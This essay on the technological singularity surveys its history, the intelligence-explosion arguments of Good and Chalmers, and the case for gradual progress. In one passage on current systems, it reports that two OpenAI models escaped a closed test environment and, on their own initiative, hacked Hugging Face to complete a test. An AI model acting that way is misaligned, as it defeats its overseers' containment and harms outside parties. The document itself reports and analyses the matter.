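# The singularity: realistic prospect or imaginative device?

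## What "the singularity" means and where the idea came from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical time when machine intelligence, or technology as a whole, changes so fast that people living before it cannot foresee life after it. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century, and in 2026 business leaders began to apply it to the present. Kahn's *Welcome to the singularity* (2026) collects their statements for *Fortune* magazine. Elon Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity." Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, wrote to investors in August that the world had entered it on January 1. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun in 2026, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was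 only "in the foothills." Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed with Musk in July. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reports that he added, on a podcast, that people used to talk about this moment "at the lunch table in a very not-serious way."

The singularity could well be both a forecast, which events can bear out or refute, and a story that people use to think about the future and to persuade others. But a forecast needs a test, and the word alone doesn't provide one. The Collisons themselves called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked." Their evidence was that the number of companies incorporating through Stripe had more than doubled and that new sign-ups had risen by 50% in a year. These figures reflect how quickly people now start businesses, but they aren't evidence either way on whether machines have begun to design better machines, which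 is what some other people mean by the singularity.

### Three claims under one word

The most useful classification of these meanings is still in a short essay by Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on the risks of AI who belongs to one of the schools he describes. He identified three "logically distinct" schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil's claim of accelerating change is that technological advances speed up further advances. He argues that change is therefore faster today than it was 500 years ago, and that people who expect the next decades to resemble the last ones will be wrong. In the strong version of the claim, progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so a careful forecaster can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive.

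Yudkowsky calls Vernor Vinge's claim the event horizon, after the boundary around a black hole from which no light returns. Vinge argues that human brains have produced all technology so far, so once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from anything in the past. In its strong form, the claim is that nobody can know what a superhuman mind would do without being as clever as that mind, so the future after such a mind appears is wholly unpredictable.

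The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. Intelligence produces technology, and if technology can in turn produce greater intelligence, the two form a loop. The strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that machine intelligence far exceeds the human level before it meets any physical limit.

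Yudkowsky mainly argues that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. Someone who extends today's curve of computer performance to 2099 assumes that the curve will continue after minds smarter than ours arrive. Believers in the strong horizon claim have to reject this assumption because they think nobody can guess what such minds will do. Believers in the strong explosion claim also have to reject it because they expect progress by then to run at the speed of electronics and far outpace the old curve.

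Chess shows how each claim can hold without the others. If human engineers improve a program a little faster every year, and so regularly that next year's rating can be predicted, that is accelerating change with no loop and no horizon. If the program then passes every human player and never improves again, there is a horizon without acceleration. Nobody can predict its moves because, as Yudkowsky says of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, anyone who could would have to play at its level. Finally, if ratings stand still for fifty years until one program learns to rewrite itself and becomes unbeatable within a week, that is an explosion with no acceleration leading up to it. Onlookers can still predict what they care about most, which is that the program will win.

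The last case also shows a weakness in the strong horizon claim. Someone who cannot predict a superior player's moves can still be nearly certain of the result, provided they know what the player is trying to do. Everyone knows that a chess program aims to win, but the goals of a general machine intelligence may be in doubt.

The word's several meanings have caused misunderstandings. Yudkowsky complained of a fourth, "apocalyptism," in which outsiders hear only that some odd people expect an "unspecified huge nerd thing." Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) began their chapter surveying the case for an intelligence explosion by explaining what they were not claiming, because the public associated "singularity" with several ideas they did not want to defend. The same problem affects the statements of 2026, in which two executives can agree that the singularity is here but mean different things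 by it. Clark's *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026) uses the word for progress so quick "that it is hard for humans to keep up," which is accelerating change caused by AI. ABC News took Altman to mean that AI can now improve itself, which is the loop.

### From an obituary to a bestseller

The word comes from mathematics. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains that a mathematical singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity. The function 1/*x* does this as *x* shrinks to zero. An exponential curve keeps doubling, but its value is finite on every date, so Kurzweil's smooth curves contain no singularity in the strict sense, and his use of the name is a metaphor.

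The first known use of "singularity" to describe human history is in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann. Ulam mentions a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which he writes seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race," after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form.

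Later authors have built a good deal on that one sentence, but it is a thin foundation. Ulam puts von Neumann's words in quotation marks just before it, but not here, and he leaves open which of the two men chose the term. In a letter sent with the first draft to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) described the draft as "written in haste." If the two friends did mean the phrase technically, it suggests lost predictability more than enormous speed. Near an *essential* singularity, a function comes as close as you like to every possible value instead of simply heading for infinity, so no trend leads up to the point.

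Von Neumann had come closer to the idea of an intelligence explosion in his theory of automata (self-operating machines). *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) quotes passages in which he argued that a machine below some critical size can build only machines simpler than itself, but that a machine above that size can build more complex ones, and the process "can become explosive." *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces a related thought to Alan Turing, who expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers."

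Good was already writing of an "explosion" in a 1959 report. He wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that people would hand all the problems of science over to machines. The quotation collector Pablo Stafforini reprints the passage. Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, contains the famous version. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

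Good's paper spends about four pages on ultraintelligent machines and their value, and most of the rest on a theory of how groups of brain cells represent meaning. According to his own note, reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, the text grew out of talks in 1962 and 1963, one of them at a neuropsychiatric institute in Los Angeles. Good was a working scientist, and he labeled his ideas about brains and machines as speculation. The paper also contains an early form of the horizon claim. Ultraintelligent machines will design all later machines, Good wrote, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

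Good called the first such machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." Organism.earth and History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* both stop quoting him just before that condition. History of Information adds that the film director Stanley Kubrick consulted Good while making *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so the idea moved from a technical journal to popular fiction within three years.

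Vinge was both a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction novelist. In an interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He then published a piece of about 900 words in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, which he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity." The piece opens by forecasting that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own and that history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole." A few lines later, Vinge complains that nobody can write a realistic story set more than a century ahead without putting a nuclear war in between to hold progress back.

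Ten years later, Vinge made the full case in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. The paper describes the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality ..." It lists four ways to get there: computers that "wake up," large networks that do so together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge argues as a forecaster would, basing much of his case on the steady improvement of computer hardware, giving dates, and saying what people would observe if he were wrong. In that case, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work. Yet nine of the paper's thirty numbered references are works of science fiction, two of them his own.

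Vinge also distinguishes his idea from von Neumann's, which he takes to mean ordinary progress, only faster. Vinge considers the creation of superhuman minds essential to the singularity, and says that without it the world would get merely "a glut of technical riches." By that standard, a surge in new companies, or even in scientific papers, would not count as a singularity unless something more intelligent than people were driving it.

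Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, brought the word to a mass readership and changed its sense. In the first chapter, he describes the singularity as a period rather than a point, in which technological change becomes so fast and deep "that human life will be irreversibly transformed." He does not treat this transformation as unknowable, and predicts that people will merge with their machines and that most "human" intelligence will become non-biological. He reaches these predictions by extending exponential trends in information technology, and in that respect the book is a forecast. In the prologue, however, he calls the book a "story" of destiny and quotes a poet who says that the universe consists of stories, not atoms.

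### Recursive self-improvement

Good's loop is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. Zhang and colleagues distinguish this mechanism from an intelligence explosion, which is the process it might drive, and a singularity, which is the supposed end state. The mechanism can therefore exist without the other two, for example if each round of improvement yields a smaller gain than the one before.

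Today the loop runs through a company, not a lone machine rewriting its own code. Engineers train a model, then use it to write software for training the next model, run experiments comparing training methods, and produce and grade material for the next model to learn from. After a large training run, the new model takes over the same jobs. People still choose the goals, buy the chips and decide what counts as an improvement. Clark says Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. Code volume is a poor measure of progress, but the figure does show that the loop is in daily use.

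Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, improves chip technology, or speeds up chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, since each round takes only as long as training a new model. The chip production loop has the longest, because it requires building factories.

Zhang and colleagues use a stricter test than the plain definition above. They count self-improvement as strong only if a system gets better at *improving*, not just at its tasks, and they find that no system in use has convincingly done this. Most self-improvement loops that run without outside help stall after a few rounds. However, much of their evidence on stalling dates from 2023 and 2024 and concerns models far weaker than current ones.

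This question already bears on current AI systems. Clark told an audience of economists and bankers that AI systems are already more capable and efficient at writing software than the vast majority of professional engineers, and that they have supplied core insights in work on famous mathematical problems. In October 2026, Kahn reports, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical papers written by an unreleased model and addressing more than 370 open problems. Biologists have used AI to design viruses from scratch, and AI systems can operate laboratory equipment remotely. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and, on their own initiative, hacked another technology company, Hugging Face, to get material that would help them complete the test.

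People who look at these facts take four main positions, which can overlap. Some expect an intelligence explosion, because machines that do AI research will make the next machines better at it, and the gains will compound. Others accept that AI helps to build AI but expect gradual progress, because each further step takes more effort and depends on chips, experiments and institutions that do not speed up at the same rate. A third group treats the singularity mainly as a device for imagining the future, useful for the questions it raises whether or not it ever happens. A fourth group objects to the phrase "technology improves itself" because they think it hides the engineers, investors and governments who decide what to build and could decide otherwise.

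## The case that machine intelligence will improve itself rapidly

People who expect an intelligence explosion still reason much as Good did in 1965. He made the argument in a few sentences, but it is easier to judge as numbered steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would beat people at every intellectual activity, including the design of machines.
2. So it could design better machines than any human could.
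3. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on, which amounts to an intelligence explosion.

Good assumed that people could build the first such machine. He wanted them to build it soon, and opened his paper by writing that human survival depends on its "early construction."

The argument has a gap between steps 2 and 3. A machine might design better machines than people can and still be unable to design anything better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) closes this gap in *The Singularity* by assuming that people design the first ultraintelligent machine. That machine is then one of the machines people can design, so if it can design something better than all of those, it can design something better than itself. The assumption does not settle whether its successor can do the same, and the whole case depends on that.

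### Chalmers's version

Chalmers starts earlier than Good, with machines that merely equal people. By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++," or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He then argues in four steps, and attaches the condition "absent defeaters" to each:

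1. People will create AI before long.
2. Once they have AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Many believers in a singularity expect it much sooner, but he wanted a claim that didn't depend on their timetables.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, a ban on the research, and a lack of interest in it. Chalmers limits the term this way because "there will be superintelligence unless something prevents it" would be a nearly empty claim. Still, as the philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) points out, the likelihood of AI++ depends on the likelihood of defeaters. Chalmers thinks the most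 likely ones concern motives, since people or the machines themselves may decide not to build the next system.

Shortages of energy or money can also count as defeaters, though Chalmers admits in a footnote that a shortage might instead mean the ability was never there. This affects how much the conclusion is worth. If the next generation of machines needs more chips than anyone can supply, Chalmers's qualified conclusion can be true and superintelligence may still never arrive.

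In 2010 Chalmers defended the first premise, that people will build human-level AI, by arguing that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. He added that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster. He conceded that every path to AI had so far been surprisingly difficult. The premise looks much safer now that AI systems settle famous mathematical problems, though they still fail at some jobs that many people do easily.

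Chalmers's defense of the second premise depends on whether people will create AI by an *extendible* method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children, the usual way to create human-level intelligence, isn't extendible. Copying a brain neuron by neuron may not be extendible either, because past a certain point a more accurate copy is no smarter. Machine learning is a better candidate, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, and engineers have been improving the method for years.

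### The proportionality premise

The third premise is the hard one. Suppose that people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, and that each 10% increase in a designer's intelligence makes the machines it can build 10% more intelligent. The first machine can then build a second one 10% more intelligent than itself, the second can build a third, and so on. After *n* rounds, machine intelligence is 1.1ⁿ times the human level, and it passes 100 times that level in the 49th round.

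The second supposition is what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He also states it formally. Let G(*x*) be the intelligence of a system *x*, and G′(*x*) the intelligence of the most intelligent system that *x* could create. For people, G′ must be greater than G, or the process never starts. After that, for any two systems *a* and *b* in the chain, with *a* the more intelligent, the thesis requires that

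G′(*a*) / G′(*b*) ≥ G(*a*) / G(*b*).

Without this condition, there may be no explosion even if every machine succeeds in designing a better one. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% gain that leads to a gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Even if this series continues forever, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the human level. Each machine is still smarter than its maker, as Good said it would be, but the total gain is too small to call an explosion. Most of the dispute between those who expect an explosion and those who expect gradual progress is about whether returns diminish in this way.

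Chalmers makes the thesis easier to satisfy by narrowing it. It has to hold only for some family of systems that people can build, and fifty or a hundred rounds would be enough. The thesis also depends on how intelligence is measured. On a logarithmic scale, the same series of machines rises by equal steps, with no explosion, so Chalmers limits the claim to scales that roughly match ordinary judgments of intelligence. Researchers have not agreed on such a scale for machines far more intelligent than people, which makes the thesis very hard to test directly.

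Chalmers offers fairly little positive evidence for the thesis. He observes that small differences between people can have large effects on what they design, and compares Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed "nothing of importance." If anything, he thinks, a 10% gain in ability would lead to a gain of more than 10% in the next generation. The comparison shows that a modest difference in ability can have a large effect once. It is much weaker evidence that the same thing would happen fifty times in a row, with each step starting from a harder problem than the last.

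### Copies, speed and software

Some reasons to expect rapid progress don't depend on each machine being a better designer than the one before. A human researcher takes decades to raise and educate, but once a company has trained a model that can do the researcher's job, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. In January 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel drew attention to these "collective advantages" of AI systems, which people can copy, merge, and distill (train a smaller, cheaper model to imitate a larger one). None of this requires a system more intelligent than a person. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (February 2026), the policy analyst Dean Ball expected the effective workforce of each leading American AI company to grow within a year or two from a few thousand to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands, with AI systems making up most of the total.

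Speed is a second advantage, and Chalmers traces the argument for a "speed explosion" to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose chip designers take two years to double the speed of computers. If machines take over the design work and run on the new chips, they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The doubling times (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …) add up to four years, by which time speed would be infinite. Physics rules out infinite speed, but Chalmers argues that human thought is probably nowhere near the physical limits, so the process could still go a long way before it stopped.

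Chalmers counts speed separately from intelligence because a faster mind is not necessarily a better one. He argues that even if gains in intelligence shrank from one generation to the next, a limited gain combined with a large increase in speed would produce at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

There is also no evident reason why intelligence should stop at the human level. Chalmers writes that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the highest possible level. A more serious worry is that human intelligence may be a local peak, where any small change would make it worse. He thinks this unlikely because minds can vary in so many ways, and because designers, unlike evolution, can go straight to a promising design without passing through the intermediate ones.

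All of this would still be slow if better AI always required new chip factories. Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought argue that it doesn't, because better software gets more out of the chips a company already owns. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) offers some support, describing a study that Patel carried out with Jerry Han, a Princeton student. They compared the data and model designs that developers used between 2019 and 2026 for pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, and the data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial text. An AI system that could do an ordinary AI researcher's job could presumably do this work as well. Software research still needs computing power, however, and this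 study used up to about $100,000 worth of it.

### Why AI research may be easy to automate

Good's first step is to count the design of machines as an intellectual activity. Patel (2026) goes further in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, arguing that AI research is a kind of intellectual activity at which current systems are already very good. He had changed his mind, having argued for the previous year and a half that the models' poor ability to learn limited their usefulness at work.

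Progress in mathematics persuaded Patel. By his account, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve high-school competition problems in 2024. They reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In 2026 an OpenAI system solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. He notes that these systems do best on well-defined problems whose answers somebody can check. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence so far that AI can ask "powerful questions" or open up new fields of mathematics.

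Patel accepts this limitation but denies that it matters much for AI research. Mathematicians prove things mainly to understand them, so a machine that settles thousands of minor conjectures gives them little of what they want. AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and they don't much care why, so a machine that worked through thousands of minor ideas would be very valuable to them. Patel's example is the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, which researchers published in 2017. Its central technique, attention, was already familiar, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Inventing it took persistence and a new combination of known ideas more than deep theory.

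One of Patel's critics, Cindy Wu, objects that the difficult part is deciding what to measure. If researchers pick a poor measure, a machine will learn to score well on it without getting better at anything else. Patel replies that good measures exist. Researchers can check how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity. Text prediction is precise and quick to compute, and developers already rely on it. The relativity test is a much better measure of what people mean by intelligence, but nobody could use it to compare a thousand small changes to a training method. Patel's argument is probably stronger for everyday improvements, while Wu's is stronger for discoveries that would make a new model different in kind from the old ones.

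### Acceleration and runaway

AI can speed up AI research without causing an intelligence explosion. If it makes a company's researchers twice as fast and the speedup stays constant, progress continues at double the old rate. An intelligence explosion would require self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if outside inputs such as researchers and computing power don't grow. Much of the public discussion treats evidence that AI speeds up research as evidence of self-sustaining acceleration.

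In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects that within a few years models will surpass people at the engineering needed to train AI across large numbers of chips, and that this will make experiments far easier. But he thinks it won't make the models "dramatically different in nature," and that good ideas will become scarcer relative to good engineering. He suspects that researchers inside AI companies foresee an intelligence explosion because they watch the engineering accelerate every day.

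The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects runaway self-improvement in AI. It became known for the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which drew on past trends, war games, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the runaway would probably happen on roughly the scenario's schedule after all. Their main evidence comes from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, whose staff had spent three months inside Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone, which puts the real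 world five months ahead of the scenario.

A speed-up of 1.7 times is acceleration, but predicting a runaway from it requires extrapolation. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain their preferred method for forecasting one milestone along the way. They take the speed-up that AI gives to programmers, subtract one, and estimate how quickly the remainder doubles. They then extend the trend to the point at which the leading company would sooner fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. A later milestone is the point at which a company would choose its AI researchers, working without humans, over the best human research team in the world, working without AI. The forecast is reasonable if the doubling continues, but METR's estimate measures only the current pace, and the dispute is over whether the process will keep accelerating.

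Patel also cites METR, along with figures from the companies. Among OpenAI's researchers, the heaviest 10% of AI users went from using about $1,000 worth of internal coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. These figures are good evidence that researchers increasingly rely on AI, but weaker evidence of how fast the models improve, because a researcher can spend seven times as much on agents without making seven times as many discoveries. Patel goes further than the figures alone would support, predicting that once AI matches the best human researchers, a single year will bring as much progress as the period between the models GPT-3 and GPT-6.

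Harry Booth reported in TIME (*Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*, 2026) that the people building AI fear its progress will soon "accelerate violently." The companies' written statements are more cautious. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a trend that, "taken far enough, and given enough compute," leads to a system that can design and develop its own successor without human help. It adds that this is not inevitable and has not happened yet. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for this stage. Others use it for any contribution by AI to the next model, which is one reason people disagree about whether it has begun.

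ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), a story by the Associated Press, shows how far the companies differ over rapid self-improvement. OpenAI has built what it calls an automated "research intern," which can handle well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028, but says people should not necessarily pursue rapid self-improvement. Elon Musk seemed keener, and said in March that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" as his company, xAI, improved its Grok models.

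The same story quotes two academics who disagree about how significant this is. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says a mild form of the loop has been running for years, and that earlier experiments in having AI train AI brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, thinks the companies are now much closer to such leaps. He says the work speeds up as AI does more of it, because AI operates so much faster than people. He also calls the project probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity."

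A runaway doesn't have to be infinite, either. Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that growth can be faster than exponential without heading for infinity at a fixed date. It heads for infinity at a fixed date only if the generation time, the time one full round of the loop takes, shrinks rapidly toward zero, as it does in the speed explosion. Patel's forecast of many years' progress in one year doesn't require such extreme growth.

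### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Most of the argument so far assumes that it makes sense to call one system 10% more intelligent than another. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument and complained, in an article carried by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers's published paper does define them, but only as degrees of intelligence, so the complaint still has some force. Many researchers believe that a general intelligence underlies people's mental abilities, while others think there are many abilities with no single thing behind them. Even if one measure suits people, it may not suit machines. Patel mentions that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do the work of his video editor, and it's hard to see what single score would describe such a system.

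Chalmers replies that the argument can do without the word "intelligence." It needs some capacity, G, that is self-amplifying, meaning that an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. People must be able to create systems with more G than they have, and there must be some other capacity, H, that people care about and that rises when G rises far enough. For example, G might be programming skill and H some kind of scientific reasoning. G then explodes as intelligence did in the original argument, and H rises with it.

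The connection between G and H can be loose. Suppose that H becomes 100 times greater only when G becomes 1,000 times greater. If G grows by 10% a round, this takes 73 rounds, instead of the 49 it would take if H grew in proportion to G. G doesn't have to correlate with H itself, as long as it correlates with the ability to create systems that have H. Chalmers's example is happiness. Good designers may be no happier than anyone else, but they might be better at designing happy systems.

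In 2026 the obvious candidate for G is skill at AI research. Patel gives some evidence that other abilities would follow, citing two cases in which narrow work on AI had broad results. Researchers developed the transformer to improve machine translation, and it also turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images. Reasoning models work through a problem in steps before answering. Researchers first developed them on school mathematics and simple programming tasks, and they are now useful in many other fields.

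Chalmers's reply is a good answer to the objection that intelligence is not one quantity, but it still relies on the hardest premise, the proportionality thesis, which now applies to G. If each gain in research skill makes the next one harder, G levels off and so does H. The reply also doesn't settle which other abilities would improve with G. Chalmers calls this a "substantive open question," and finds the connection more plausible for science than for happiness, and for calculation than for wisdom. The reply also sets no limit on how far H might lag behind G. Lambert's forecast could be right about machines that are superhuman at AI engineering, but those machines might still take a long time to become much better at anything else.

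## The case that self-improvement will stay gradual

Some people who expect gradual progress think the machines themselves will improve slowly. They have to reject Chalmers's argument, usually by denying the proportionality thesis. Others expect the machines to improve quickly but think hospitals, courts and factories will take decades to change as a result. They can accept nearly all of Chalmers's argument, because it ends with a superintelligent machine and leaves open what happens to everyone else.

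### Ideas get harder to find

Since the early 1970s, chipmakers have doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a pattern called Moore's law. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that the doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did at the start. They report that wherever they looked, across industries, products and individual firms, research effort rises substantially while progress per researcher falls sharply.

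The chip figures cover 1971 to 2014. If research effort grew at a steady rate over that period, the industry had to double it about every ten years, and each doubling of chip density took roughly 14% more effort than the one before.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, uses this finding to argue against an intelligence explosion. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easiest fish are caught first, so the wait between catches grows from minutes to days or weeks. He finds the same pattern outside computing. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields per acre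 fell by 15%.

Thorstad thinks research slows mainly because any sensible researcher, human or machine, makes the easy discoveries first and leaves the harder ones for later. Research also slows because people have more and more to learn before they can contribute, and he accepts that machines could do better here because they are very good at storing knowledge. The growing difficulty of discoveries hardly matters to a project that aims to go a little beyond current knowledge, but runaway self-improvement needs gains that compound over many rounds, and the difficulty compounds over those rounds too.

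Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion would need accelerating growth, sustained until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and that nobody has offered strong enough evidence for so unusual a claim. He doesn't claim that an explosion is impossible. Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person comes from the first years of computing, when hardly anyone had looked for ideas in the field. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, so the example doesn't clearly connect intelligence with the ability to design intelligent machines.

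The best reply is that improvements do get harder to find, but the number of researchers looking for them can grow too. Better chips never produced more chip designers, so the industry had to hire them. When a company's researchers are AI systems, each improvement lets it do more research, because it can run more copies of them or run them faster. Suppose each doubling of AI software's efficiency takes 14% more research than the last, but also doubles the number of AI researchers the company can run. Each doubling would then arrive sooner than the last, provided the extra researchers had enough computing power for their experiments. Real software may be much harder to improve than that. Progress speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and a figure from an industry of human researchers can't show whether it will.

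In *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to Thorstad and other recent skeptics, Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author separate a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend. This seems right, because the version Thorstad attacks is very demanding. AI could transform research long before it was a thousand times as intelligent as a person.

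The same point applies to Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole process can get at most ten times faster. In AI the slow part might be building a chip factory, which costs billions of dollars, or shrinking transistors that are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. A tenfold limit rules out endless acceleration, but it is far above the roughly 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI at Anthropic. Progress could therefore accelerate a great deal before reaching it.

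Some evidence for diminishing returns depends heavily on the choice of scale. Thorstad cites a survey in which computing power grew exponentially while performance rose linearly in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modeling of oil reservoirs. But a fixed gap in chess ratings means the same odds of winning, so a linear rise in rating points is exponential growth in the odds of beating a given opponent. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, compares rising research spending with shrinking yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit, however quickly the models are improving.

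Recent results weaken one part of Thorstad's argument. He raised the possibility that algorithms were already close to the best achievable, since computer scientists had worked on them for so long. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several tasks on which AI agents have since beaten human experts, including speeding up the training of small language models and using weaker models to train stronger ones, so there was evidently still room for improvement. These results don't weaken the broader finding that each improvement tends to take more effort than the last, because they don't show that the next improvements will be as easy to find.

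### Intelligence depends on its surroundings

In late 2017 François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, published an essay called "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion." He later changed "Impossibility" to "Implausibility." In his own summary, reproduced in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet wrote that intelligence is "situational" and that general intelligence doesn't exist. He argued that a brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and that most human intelligence is stored outside the brain, in civilization. He thought the environment was now the bottleneck. If so, a machine with a much better "brain" would achieve little more than its surroundings allowed.

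Chollet also made a claim he called "purely empirical" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018). None of the billions of human brains that have existed has designed an intelligence greater than itself, so he concluded that a single brain can't do it in one lifetime.

This is true, but it barely weakens the case for an explosion. Hardly any of those billions of people ever tried, and almost none of them had a computer. No single brain could design an airliner alone either, but groups of people with libraries and factories do so routinely, and the loop in an AI company likewise runs through many people and machines. The point about surroundings is stronger, but surroundings can't explain everything. A chimpanzee raised in a human home has the benefit of human culture and still doesn't learn mathematics, so something about the brain matters too. AI systems also start with a good deal of civilization available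 to them, because they learn from its written record.

This skeptical argument has weakened more than the others. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports that OpenAI may have used as many as 10,000 agents working together to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Chollet could fairly say that such a group is closer to a society than to a single brain, but its members were machines, and OpenAI could create as many as it could afford to run.

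Chollet's own work has also moved some distance from his earlier view. In 2019 he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience, and built a set of puzzles, ARC, to measure it. This definition treats intelligence as something a tester can measure in one system. The newer versions of ARC have not stayed difficult for long. Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the second version. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on it, according to ARC Prize results that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted. On the third version, released in March 2026, Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one that suited OpenAI's models.

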